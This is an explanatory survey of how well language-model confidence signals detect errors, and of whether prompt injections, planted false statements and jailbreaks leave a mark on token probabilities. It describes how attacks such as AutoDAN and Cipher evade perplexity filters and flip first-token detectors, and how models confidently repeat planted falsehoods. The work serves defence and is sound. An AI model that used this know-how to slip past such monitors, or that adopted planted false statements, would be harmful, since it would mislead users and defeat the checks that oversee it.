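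Yax and colleagues' explanation is that a model has access only to its own beliefs. It can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and may have no internal way to tell them apart. On questions close to its training data, it can learn from experience which topics it tends to get wrong, much as an outside observer could. On unfamiliar questions it has no such record, so it relies on how settled its answer is. The models tested were small and answered without reasoning, so larger ones that reason first may do better. But the finding indicates that confidence is least likely to catch errors a model makes consistently. If the refund agent always reads 03/04 as 4 March when the customer meant 3 April, its confidence will be just as high as when it reads a date correctly.

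## Do token probabilities and repeated answers track error better?

On short factual questions, token probabilities and agreement among repeated answers usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence does. How much better depends on how researchers measure each signal. Agreement becomes less informative after reinforcement learning, which developers use heavily to train reasoning models. Neither signal reliably detects a mistake that the model makes every time.

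### Three measures on one answer

Suppose a customer sends the shop a blurred receipt, and the refund agent reads the purchase date as "3 April", which we can treat as two tokens. For the first token, the model gave "3" a probability of 70%, "April" 20% (the start of "April 3") and "4" 10% (the start of "4 March"). After "3", it gave "April" 60% and "March" 40%.

The mean token log-probability averages the logarithms of the probabilities of the $N$ tokens that the model wrote:

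$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i = \frac{\ln 0.7 + \ln 0.6}{2} = -0.43$$

Undoing the logarithm gives 0.65, a typical probability per token. Dividing by $N$ is the usual adjustment for length. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) note in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that this adjustment has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification. An average can also hide the one token that matters. If a refund confirmation has 29 tokens at 99% and one token, the amount, at 50%, the typical probability is still about 97%, so it can help to look at the least likely token as well.

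Token entropy uses the model's whole distribution at position $i$, where $p_i(w)$ is the probability of token $w$:

$$H_i = -\sum_{w} p_i(w)\log p_i(w)$$

The entropy is 0.80 at the first position of the date and 0.67 at the second, so the mean is 0.74. If the model had put all its probability on one token at each position, the entropy would be zero.

For sample agreement, let $a$ be the answer the application intends to use and $a_1, \dots, a_K$ the repeated answers:

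$$A = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_k = a]$$

With the probabilities above, ten repeats would typically give "3 April" four times, "3 March" three times, "April 3" twice and "4 March" once. Agreement is 40% if the application compares the exact wording, but 60% if it counts "April 3" and "3 April" as the same answer.

### Counting meanings instead of wordings

Semantic entropy solves this wording problem by grouping answers with the same meaning before it computes the entropy. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). The application samples several answers, then uses a language model to check whether each of two answers implies the other. If so, they go into the same cluster. The semantic entropy is

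$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{c} P(c)\log P(c),$$

where $P(c)$ is the total probability of the answers in cluster $c$. Without token probabilities, the application can use the share of samples in each cluster instead. For the receipt, the clusters hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the answers, which gives a semantic entropy of 0.90. Treating the four wordings as four different answers would give 1.28 and overstate the model's doubt.

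Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy in 30 combinations of models and question sets, sampling ten answers per question. Its average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning and 0.70 for P(True), which asks the model whether its finished answer is true. The models tested, such as LLaMA 2, are now old.

The clustering can also cause errors. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these answers in different clusters and flagged the answer as unreliable, although they don't contradict each other. A developer has to decide which differences matter. For a warranty that runs out on a particular day, the shop might want to count "April" and "3 April" as different answers.

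Long answers need another approach, because two correct biographies of the same person can differ in many ways. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) checked them sentence by sentence. GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style biographical passages, then 20 more versions of each. A second model judged whether each of the other versions supported each sentence in the original, and the sentence's score was the share of versions that did not support it. If GPT-3 had invented a person's birthplace, the other versions would probably name different ones.

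Annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The sentence scores, averaged over each passage, had a correlation of 0.78 with the annotators' judgements, compared with 0.57 for GPT-3's mean token log-probability. The team also tried estimating GPT-3's token probabilities with LLaMA, a model it could run itself. This worked much worse, with correlations of at most 0.36, one of them negative. A developer whose provider withholds token probabilities therefore can't simply substitute another model's.

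### The first token

Sampling ten extra answers is expensive, and for short answers it may be unnecessary. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, looked only at the first meaningful token of a single answer, skipping any preamble such as "Answer:". They defined first-token confidence as

$$\phi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log K},$$

where $H$ is the entropy over the $K = 100$ most likely tokens at that position. The score is 1 if the model puts all its probability on one token and 0 if it spreads it evenly over the hundred. They tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of two trivia datasets. The AUROCs below are averages over the three models.

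| Signal | Answers generated per question | PopQA | TriviaQA | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 1 | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
| Sample agreement by meaning | 11 | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
| Sample agreement by exact wording | 11 | 0.834 | 0.748 | 0.791 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 |

First-token confidence did at least as well as meaning-based agreement with about one eleventh of the generation compute, not counting the compute for clustering. Its lead was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two as matching. The two signals had an average correlation of 0.67, and combining them raised AUROC by only 0.02 over first-token confidence alone. So on such questions, repeated sampling mostly recovers uncertainty that first-token confidence already captures.

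First-token confidence can fail on the blurred receipt. The model's main doubt is between March and April, but "3 April" and "3 March" both start with "3", so this doubt doesn't appear at the first token. Some of the entropy at that token comes from the harmless choice between "3 April" and "April 3". First-token confidence suits answers that can be identified by their first token, such as the name of a capital city or perhaps "approve" and "decline". Gabriel and Wang did not test long answers, answers based on retrieved documents, languages other than English, or larger models. They warn that the score will not reliably flag a false answer to which the model gives high probability.

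The method also needs token probabilities, which most of the newest commercial models don't provide. Support among older models varies. Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them when J_Kvt asked about newer Gemini models. Another user reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests to previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked and then began to fail. A gate built on this signal can therefore stop working even if its developer changes nothing.

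On OpenAI's forum, a post titled *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message saying that token probabilities are not available for reasoning models. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who wanted them as a confidence signal could get them from both models by turning reasoning off. But the list came back empty when the developer also required the answer to follow a fixed data format, which many applications need. An interface that does return token probabilities may still return too few. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes a limit of five alternatives per position, while Gabriel and Wang used a hundred.

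### The same answer, measured differently

A model's token probabilities depend on all the text before the answer, so the same answer can have very different probabilities. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured how much this affects comparisons with stated confidence. Five open models answered questions from four datasets and stated how likely each answer was to be right. Kim and Kang kept the answers, stated confidence and correctness labels fixed, then read each answer's token probability in several contexts, including after the bare question and after the prompt that had produced the answer.

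After the bare question, token probability was a poor signal, with an average AUROC of 0.57 against 0.70 for stated confidence. After the original prompt, its AUROC rose to 0.76, better than that of stated confidence. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the better signal changed with the prompt by more than chance would explain. The choice of prompt may partly explain why earlier studies disagree. The first-token results fit this pattern, because Gabriel and Wang read the probabilities as the model produced its answer.

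Changing the prompt also shifted the average token score, from 0.15 after the bare question to 0.73 after the original prompt. A threshold of 0.5 could block most answers with one prompt and release most of them with the other. Most of the change in AUROC came from the instruction, even when it only asked for a short guess and didn't mention confidence. Developers should read the probabilities under the prompt that the application uses, and reset the threshold whenever they edit that prompt. Results on multiple-choice questions were less sensitive to the prompt, and the method with the best AUROC never changed. This is a point in favour of giving an agent a fixed set of options.

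Kim and Kang also had the models rate answers they hadn't written, as when an application uses one model to check another's work. On average, the models gave a correct answer only about 6 points more confidence than another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question. They gave both answers the same confidence in 46% of the pairs and gave the wrong answer more confidence in 22%.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, found a similar weakness across 10 ways of estimating confidence and 11 models. Most methods gave stable scores when only the wording of the prompt or answer changed, but their scores responded poorly when the answer's meaning changed. This stability doesn't contradict Kim and Kang, because Xia and colleagues varied how the prompt phrased the task, not whether it asked for confidence. They left out sampling-based methods because their test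 compares scores across repeated answers.

A score that hardly changes is robust but may contain little information about the answer. Xia and colleagues use a simulation to show that ordinary measures can fail to detect this. They assigned each question a difficulty and used an estimator based only on that difficulty. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, better than most of the real signals above. If the refund agent's score worked this way, it would mostly measure how hard each email is to process. An easy email would get a high score whether the agent chose the right customer's card or a stranger's.

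### Why reinforcement learning narrows the range of answers

A base model, which has only learned to predict text, tends to repeat an answer about as often as that answer is right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers per question from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, including the small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly. On questions where 70% of a model's answers agreed, the most common answer was right about 70% of the time.

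Their explanation is that pretraining penalises miscalibration. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model would predict its training text better if it moved some probability away from that answer, and training tends to find such easy improvements. This works only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, which answers it is likely to give.

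Reinforcement learning has a different effect, because it rewards only right answers. Suppose the model gives 3 April a probability of 60%, 3 March 30% and 4 March 10%, and that these match how often each date is right on receipts like this one. If a right answer earns one point, sampling in proportion to these probabilities earns $0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.46$ points on average, while always answering 3 April earns 0.60. Training therefore pushes the model towards giving the same answer every time. Agreement between repeated answers rises towards 100%, but the answer is still right only 60% of the time.

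Developers usually limit this by penalising the model for moving far from its starting point. In the standard theory, which Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026) use in *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models*, the best policy under such a penalty is

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability the starting model gave answer $y$, $R(y)$ is the expected reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The original formula covers whole chains of reasoning, but it has the same form for answers. With a strong penalty ($\beta = 1$), the probability of 3 April rises from 60% to 68%. With a weak penalty ($\beta = 0.1$), it rises to 97%. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) adds that this type of penalty itself favours concentrating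 on a single solution, and that the alternative that would preserve variety is impractical to compute.

Experiments support this account. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. The base version and one trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated. A version trained further on pairs of answers, one rated better than the other, was much less well calibrated. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on checkable problems can make entropy collapse, and that models with more severe collapse are worse calibrated.

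Written reasoning also distorts sample agreement, making it sometimes too high and sometimes too low as a measure of accuracy. It was too low on school mathematics, where the base models' most common answer after reasoning was almost always right even though many samples disagreed with it. Podolak and Verma found that reasoning made stated confidence more informative, so a change that helps one signal can distort another.

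Biéchy and colleagues tested what this means for applications that see only a model's text. They used four reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on three datasets. Their baseline was plain repeated sampling, with ten answers per question. They compared it with asking a separate run of the model how confident it was in the answer, and with paraphrasing the question before each repeat to try to draw out more variation.

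Neither stated confidence nor paraphrasing improved much on the baseline. Each was compared with it 36 times, once for each combination of model, dataset and calibration measure. Stated confidence was never significantly better, and its ECE was 8.6% higher on average. Paraphrasing was significantly better in three comparisons and worse in three. If the refund agent runs on a reasoning model, the shop probably gains little by rewording the customer's email ten times instead of submitting it ten times unchanged.

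The team did get more varied answers by borrowing prompt transformations from jailbreaks and applying them to harmless questions. Their theory predicts this if the prompts partly undo the narrowing, though they say the evidence is indirect. The best version reduced ECE by 15.8% on average, or 0.068 in absolute terms, without significantly reducing accuracy. Another version was significantly better than the baseline in 18 of the 36 comparisons. These results are about calibration, so they don't show that the method is any better at ranking wrong answers below right ones. The method would also be awkward to use in a security gate, because model providers try to block such prompts and the application's own jailbreak filter might block them too.

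Developers who train their own model could instead change what they reward. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) adds a second reward to the usual one for right answers. This second reward encourages sampled answers to agree when they are right and discourages agreement when they are wrong.

### Errors that repeat

If a model's answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but answers that agree can all be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy targets answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another run might give a different answer. It doesn't address mistakes that a model has learned from its training data and repeats consistently.

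Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They sampled 15 further answers to every question a model got wrong, and counted the error as self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer. They then tested how well several signals separated each type of error from right answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four open models and two datasets.

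| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe that also reads a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the first three signals at detecting errors that vary, but generally the worst at detecting errors that repeat. It often did worse than chance on repeated errors because they show no disagreement by definition, while the model varies its wording or answer on some questions even when it is right. Token probability also lost most of its usefulness on repeated errors. The hidden-state probe, which needs training on labelled examples, did better, but its AUROC on these errors was only 0.69 to 0.79 when the training questions came from a different dataset. This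 fits Yax and colleagues' finding that, on unfamiliar questions, a model's learned confidence follows its consistency more than its accuracy.

Larger models still make errors that repeated sampling misses. Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As size increased, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A larger model's errors are therefore more likely to be ones that sampling misses. The team sampled at a fairly low temperature of 0.5, which makes answers more alike, so some of the repeated errors might have varied at a higher setting.

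Reinforcement learning can turn the first kind of error into the second. The starting model gives 3 April a probability of 60%, so ten repeats would all give that date less than 1% of the time. After training with the weak penalty, the probability is 97%, and all ten would give that date about three times in four. The date is still wrong on 40% of such receipts, but the shop would usually see ten matching answers and have no reason to check.

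A second model is more likely to expose these errors than more samples from the first. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues trained a probe on a second model's internal activations as it read the first model's answer, which gave the best results in the table. A shop without access to any model's internals could have another company's model read the receipt too, and send the case to an employee if the two models report different dates. That would catch many accidental mistakes, but both models would read any instruction injected into the email.

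## Do attacks leave a mark on the model's probabilities?

When a model reads an email, text that an attacker has added to it can change the probability of every token in the reply. Some attacks change these probabilities in a way a gate could detect. An instruction to answer wrongly usually makes the model much less certain, but a plausible false statement can change the answer while leaving the model about as certain as before, or more certain. Jailbreaks often disturb the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply, though the effect varies with the attack and the model, and some harmless prompts cause it too.

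### Three ways to tamper with a question

Factual questions allow a clean comparison because each has one known answer. In *Injecting Falsehoods*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who controls something between the user and the model, such as a browser extension. The attacker can read the user's question and add text to it, but can't see or edit the answer. The honest user receives a wrong answer from a model they trust.

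The team took 1,000 questions from each of three standard sets (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions) and put them to seven models, from the small Phi-3.5-mini to GPT-4o. For each model they kept only the questions it answered correctly on its own, since an attack does no damage where the model would have been wrong anyway. They then tampered with these questions in three ways:

- They added an instruction to give a wrong answer.
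- They put a false statement before the question, such as one that Angola gained independence from Spain (it was Portugal).
- They put a statement about some unrelated subject before the question.

Each model answered every tampered question ten times, in three words or fewer, and the team graded its most common answer. On average, the instruction made 55% of the answers wrong, the false statement 43% and the unrelated statement 26%. The instruction had the largest effect on GPT-4o-mini, making 85% of its answers wrong. Fastowski and colleagues suspect that training a model to follow instructions also makes it easier to corrupt this way.

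The table shows how entropy changed on TriviaQA for four of the models. The team computed it from the ten most likely tokens at each position and averaged it over the answer.

| Model | Entropy, no attack | Entropy, instruction | Entropy, false statement | Entropy, unrelated statement | Wrong after instruction | Wrong after false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 35% | 7% |
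| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 25% | 39% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 73% | 64% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 43% | 69% |

The instruction raised entropy sharply in every model, from 0.18 to 0.94 in GPT-4o-mini. The false statement barely changed entropy, although it did more damage than the instruction in two of these four models. After the false statement, Phi-3.5-mini answered 69% of the questions wrong and was slightly more certain on average than before the attack. On HotpotQA its entropy fell further, from 0.35 to 0.26, with about the same share of wrong answers. A gate that holds back uncertain answers would catch many of the answers corrupted by the instruction but release most of those corrupted by the false statement.

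GPT-4o resisted the false statements much better than the small models, but its entropy was no more useful as a warning than theirs. On HotpotQA, a quarter of its answers became wrong while its entropy rose only from 0.27 to 0.31.

These averages include answers where the attack failed. Fastowski and colleagues also compared right and wrong answers under attack and found clear differences in uncertainty. But they report only the size of each difference, not its direction, so the comparison does not show whether answers corrupted by a false statement were more or less certain than the rest.

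### How a false statement can make a model more certain

When a prompt tells the model to answer wrongly, many answers will do. Only Barbara McClintock won the Nobel prize for discovering that genes can change position on chromosomes, but any other name is wrong, and nothing in the prompt favours Albert Einstein over Isaac Newton. The model's probability spreads over many names, and entropy rises. Entropy would also rise if an honest user asked for the name of any scientist, so the increase comes from the open-ended task and does not show that the model has detected an attack.

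A false statement has the opposite effect because it names one particular answer. Suppose that the model gives this planted answer a probability of $q$ and the right answer the remaining $1-q$. If we treat each answer as a single token, the entropy is

$$H(q) = -q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q).$$

At $q = 0.1$, where the model mostly favours the right answer, the entropy is 0.33. It peaks at 0.69 when the two answers are equally likely, then falls back to 0.33 at $q = 0.9$, where the model mostly favours the planted answer. Entropy is the same at both ends because it does not depend on which answer the model favours. A falsehood therefore makes the model less certain if it half persuades it, but can leave the model more certain than before if it fully persuades it.

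*Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation* (2024) found that models' uncertainty rose by up to 56.6% when false information led them to a wrong answer. Repeating the same false information could bring their uncertainty down again, to 52.8% below its level on the original questions. An attacker may therefore be harder to detect if they repeat false information than if they give it only once.

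The effect is strongest when the model was already unsure. On the blurred receipt, the refund agent gave 4 March only a 10% probability, and the entropy over the three possible dates was 0.90. If the customer's email says the purchase was on 4 March, the agent might give that date 90% and the other two 5% each. The entropy would then fall to 0.39, whether the statement was true or false. A dishonest customer could do this with an ordinary sentence, so a filter that looks for hidden instructions would find none.

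Misleading context can make a model more certain of a wrong answer. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) reports that models' uncertainty shrank on questions they answered correctly without context but wrongly with misleading context. Accurate context improved both correctness and confidence. This problem is hard to remove because true statements should make a model more certain. Low uncertainty may only mean that the prompt contained a usable answer, which an attacker can supply.

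Several studies show that models readily repeat such answers. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), three small models gave 2,350 answers after reading misleading passages. Of these, 59.6% repeated the planted name or fact, 36.2% were wrong in some other way, and 4.3% were right. The paper concludes that the passages make models sure of a falsehood, but these figures alone show only that the models copied it.

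A planted statement can mislead a model even when it is true. *MisleadQA* (2026) gave six models true statements that did not apply to the question. These led the models to the planted wrong answer on 29% of the questions they could otherwise answer, compared with 75% for false statements that did seem to apply. One model raised the first figure considerably, as the other five averaged 21%. A refund agent could be misled in the same way by the shop's real returns policy for another country, and checking whether each statement in an email is true would not catch the error.

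The question itself can also contain the falsehood, for instance by asking about something that doesn't exist. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) put 110 such questions to a language model that runs on users' own devices, and the model confidently invented answers to 69% of them. Comparable models from the Gemma and Llama families invented answers to only about 26% and 13%. On ordinary factual questions, the first model's confidence was close to 100% almost regardless of its accuracy.

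### One detector for each attack

Fastowski and colleagues also tried to use uncertainty to detect attacks. For each model, they trained random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees) to distinguish tampered questions from untouched ones. The classifiers used only the answer's entropy, average token probability and perplexity (one divided by the typical probability per token).

| What the detector learned to recognise | Average AUROC |
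|---|---|
| The instruction to answer wrongly | 0.95 |
| The false statement | 0.87 |
| The unrelated statement | 0.89 |
| Any of the three | 0.59 |

The last figure matters most to a developer, who can't know in advance which attack will come. It ranged from 0.52 for Phi-3.5-mini, which is close to guessing, to 0.64 for GPT-4o. According to the team, the three attacks produce different levels of uncertainty, so the classifier finds no common pattern. A developer could instead run all three specialised detectors and raise an alarm if any one fires. The team did not test this approach, and the detectors' false alarms could add up.

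The 0.87 for false statements is surprisingly high, given how little those statements changed average entropy. Fastowski and colleagues suggest this is likely because they began by removing every question the model answered incorrectly, so their untouched examples contained only correct answers. The detectors may therefore have learned partly to recognise wrong answers instead of attacks. Token probabilities can help identify wrong answers fairly well on short factual questions, even without an attack. The untouched questions also came without harmless passages, so the detectors may have learned to recognise the effect of any extra text, which an agent that reads emails will always have in its input. A harder test would include the model's ordinary mistakes and questions with harmless passages in the untouched group.

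The team also tested the detectors only on kinds of attack they had trained on. It designed a milder instruction, which asked for an alternative answer instead of a wrong one, but left it out of the detection tests. This instruction made 26% of answers wrong on average and caused a smaller rise in entropy than the blunt instruction. In GPT-4o-mini, entropy on TriviaQA rose only from 0.18 to 0.31. In LLaMA-2-13B it fell from 0.19 to 0.11, so the injected instruction left the model more certain than before, although 43% of its answers were wrong.

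The alarm is also expensive, because each warning needs ten answers to the same question.

### From strange prompts to hesitant replies

The first filters that used probabilities to catch jailbreaks appeared in 2023 and measured the perplexity of the prompt, not the reply. They worked because an early attack called GCG adds machine-generated gibberish to a request, and language models assign gibberish a very low probability.

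Attackers soon had methods that produce readable text. In *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that a perplexity filter on Llama 2 caught 99% of GCG prompts but none from AutoDAN, which searches automatically for fluent wording. A perplexity filter can even rate attacks as less suspicious than ordinary questions. In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) found AUROCs below 0.03 against Cipher, an attack that puts the request into code, because its prompts follow a fixed format with examples and were therefore more predictable than ordinary questions. An instruction in plain English, hidden in an email to the shop, would also be unlikely to set off a perplexity filter.

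Newer detectors examine the start of the reply, where compliance and refusal usually differ. Many models begin refusals with words like "I cannot" and compliant answers with words like "Sure". Suppose a model would normally refuse a request, giving "I" a 98% probability as the first token. A jailbreak that barely works might raise "Sure" to 60% and lower "I" to 35%. The model complies, but 60% is much lower than the 95% its most likely first token might have after a request for a recipe.

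Chen and colleagues suggest that this conflict may explain the hesitation they observed. They also suggest that the jailbreak text may take up much of the model's attention, or that jailbreak prompts may be unlike anything in the training data. If the last explanation is right, unusual but harmless prompts should also cause hesitation.

The conflict explanation also implies that a very strong jailbreak might not make the model uncertain. If the jailbreak raises the probability of "Sure" to 99%, the model is more confident when it starts its harmful answer than when it starts the recipe. As with a false statement, uncertainty is highest when the attack half succeeds.

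### First-token confidence

Chen and colleagues turned the hesitation into a detector with two adjustments. They put a short instruction before every prompt, such as one that tells the model it is a good assistant. This raises confidence more for harmless prompts than for jailbreaks, apparently because the jailbreak text draws attention away from the instruction. They also adjust the model's raw scores for the possible first tokens, called logits, before converting them to probabilities. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, the detector's score is

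$$P = \max_v \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_w \exp(z_w/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature. Prompts with a score below a threshold count as jailbreaks.

The temperature matters because it can change which of two prompts the model looks more certain about. Suppose the three most likely tokens have logits of 10, 9 and 1 for one prompt, and 10, 8 and 8 for another. At a temperature of 1, the top token has a probability of 73% for the first prompt and 79% for the second. At a temperature of 2, the order reverses, with 62% for the first and 58% for the second. Raising the temperature lowers the top token's probability more when it has several moderately likely alternatives, and the team found that jailbreaks tend to produce this pattern.

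They tested the method on six open models, with harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set of 520. The harmless prompts came from reasoning problems, language exercises and conversations with GPT-4. The table shows the results for the three smaller models, each with 7 billion parameters. The first AUROC column uses the temperature adjustment alone, and the other columns add the instruction.

| Attack | Model | AUROC, no instruction | AUROC, with instruction | Jailbreaks caught | False alarms |
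|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Llama 2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 2% |
| GCG | Vicuna | 0.03 | 0.73 | 62% | 28% |
| GCG | Guanaco | 0.96 | 0.95 | 90% | 11% |
| AutoDAN | Llama 2 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 93% | 13% |
| AutoDAN | Vicuna | 0.17 | 0.80 | 68% | 23% |
| AutoDAN | Guanaco | 0.71 | 0.89 | 82% | 19% |
| Cipher | Llama 2 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 98% | 4% |
| Cipher | Vicuna | 0.80 | 0.86 | 84% | 20% |
| Cipher | Guanaco | 0.49 | 0.83 | 81% | 26% |

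On Llama 2, first-token confidence is a very good detector of attacks. On Vicuna, the pattern is reversed for GCG and AutoDAN, with the model almost always more confident after these attacks than after a harmless question. Both attacks search for text that makes the model begin with a compliant phrase, so a thorough search may remove the low confidence that would otherwise reveal the attack.

An AUROC of 0.03 is as informative as one of 0.97 if the developer knows to reverse the rule. But on Vicuna, the reversed rule would fail against Cipher, which makes the model less confident, so no single threshold on raw first-token confidence can work against both attacks. The added instruction mostly corrects the direction of the signal, but the detector still flags between a fifth and just over a quarter of harmless prompts on Vicuna.

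Chen and colleagues tested one version on an unfamiliar attack. They trained the instruction on GCG and AutoDAN prompts instead of writing it by hand, then tried it against Cipher. AUROC was 0.99 on Llama 2, 0.93 on Vicuna and 0.88 on Guanaco, each slightly better than with the handwritten instruction. This is encouraging because Cipher works quite differently from the attacks used in training. But the harmless prompts were all fairly ordinary, so the results don't show how often the detector would flag an odd but innocent request. The attacks in the table were also not designed to change the detector's score.

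### Learning the pattern from examples

Since the direction of the change varies, a developer could train a classifier to learn it. Candogan and colleagues record the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five positions of the reply. They take the negative logarithms and give these 250 numbers to a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups. The method requires no extra run of the model, and the application can block a reply before the user sees it.

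They tested the classifier only on jailbreaks that a separate safety model had classified as successful. The harmless prompts were general requests, such as how to cook a steak, and short factual questions. On Llama 2, the classifier caught 99.75% of GCG prompts and all AutoDAN prompts, and flagged at most 0.25% of the harmless ones. On a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, it caught 99% of GCG prompts and 96% of AutoDAN prompts. It also caught 79% of prompts from PAIR and 84% from PAP, two attacks in which a language model writes or rewrites the request, but it flagged about 12% of harmless prompts on Vicuna.

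That false alarm rate would be a serious problem for a shop. Suppose its agent receives 1,000 honest emails and 10 attacks, and the classifier has the same overall rates as it did on Vicuna. It would catch nine of the ten attacks but also hold back 118 honest emails, so only about one alarm in fourteen would be real. Assuming the same rates is generous, because the tests cover replies to jailbreaks, not the actions of an agent with tools.

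Using only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position, the classifier caught 85% to 91% of attacks on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, with false alarm rates of 10% to 13%. The GPT-4 test had only 40 attacks, so its figure is rough. But most of the newest commercial models no longer return even these five probabilities.

How well the classifier handles a new attack depends on whether it has seen a similar one. The team trained versions on different attacks and measured the share of jailbreaks that each caught on Vicuna:

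| Attack in the test | Trained on GCG | Trained on AutoDAN | Trained on PAIR | Trained on GCG and PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98% | 0% | 34% | 99% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 99% | 13% | 2% |
| PAIR | 5% | 0% | 83% | 71% |

A classifier trained on GCG caught 71% of prompts from another attack that searches for its text in a similar way, but none from AutoDAN. One trained on PAIR caught 84% of PAP prompts, though only 25 were tested. In these tests, each family of attacks seems to leave its own mark, with none common to all jailbreaks. Candogan and colleagues consider this a minor disadvantage because retraining takes seconds. But someone first has to notice the new attack and collect successful examples of it, and until then the classifier may miss nearly every prompt that uses it.

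To their credit, they also tested unfamiliar harmless prompts. On Llama 2, the classifier flagged almost none. On Vicuna, it flagged 1.4% of science exam questions but 67.6% of programming tasks, which were absent from its training data. Adding 200 programming examples to that data reduced the rate to 8.6%. Without them, a programming assistant that used the classifier would have blocked about two thirds of legitimate requests.

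Small changes to a prompt can also change the false alarm rate. When the team told Vicuna to begin its answers to harmless questions with the phrase that GCG and AutoDAN try to produce, false alarms fell from 11.8% to 0.5%, so the classifier was not simply detecting how the reply began. A threshold may stop working when a developer edits the instructions around the question, as with the token probabilities that Kim and Kang measured.

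### Entropy in the middle layers

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and the probabilities discussed so far come from the last one. In *What Intermediate Layers Know* (June 2026), Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues looked for signs of an attack in earlier layers, while the model was still reading the prompt. They used a technique called the logit lens, which converts the model's internal state at a middle layer into next-token probabilities as if that layer were the last. This gives an entropy for almost every position in the prompt.

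They were interested in how entropy changes from token to token. A prompt with entropies of 5, 4, 3 and 2 has the same average as one with 2, 5, 3 and 4, but the first falls at every step. Their most successful measure is the share of steps that go in the direction typical of harmful prompts. For $N$ entropy values it is

$$\text{monotonicity} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=1}^{N-1}\mathbf{1}\bigl[d\,(H_{t+1}-H_t) > 0\bigr],$$

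where $d$ is −1 if entropy tends to fall over harmful prompts and +1 if it tends to rise. It fell in Llama and Qwen but rose in Gemma, so here too the direction depends on the model, and the team had to estimate it from examples.

They compared three sets of harmful requests with two sets of harmless ones, then with a third harmless set from JailbreakBench, whose prompts are designed to resemble harmful requests. The middle layer is about two thirds of the way through the model.

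| Measure and harmless prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity, middle layer, ordinary prompts | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Average entropy, middle layer, ordinary prompts | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Average entropy, final layer, ordinary prompts | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Monotonicity, middle layer, borderline prompts | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

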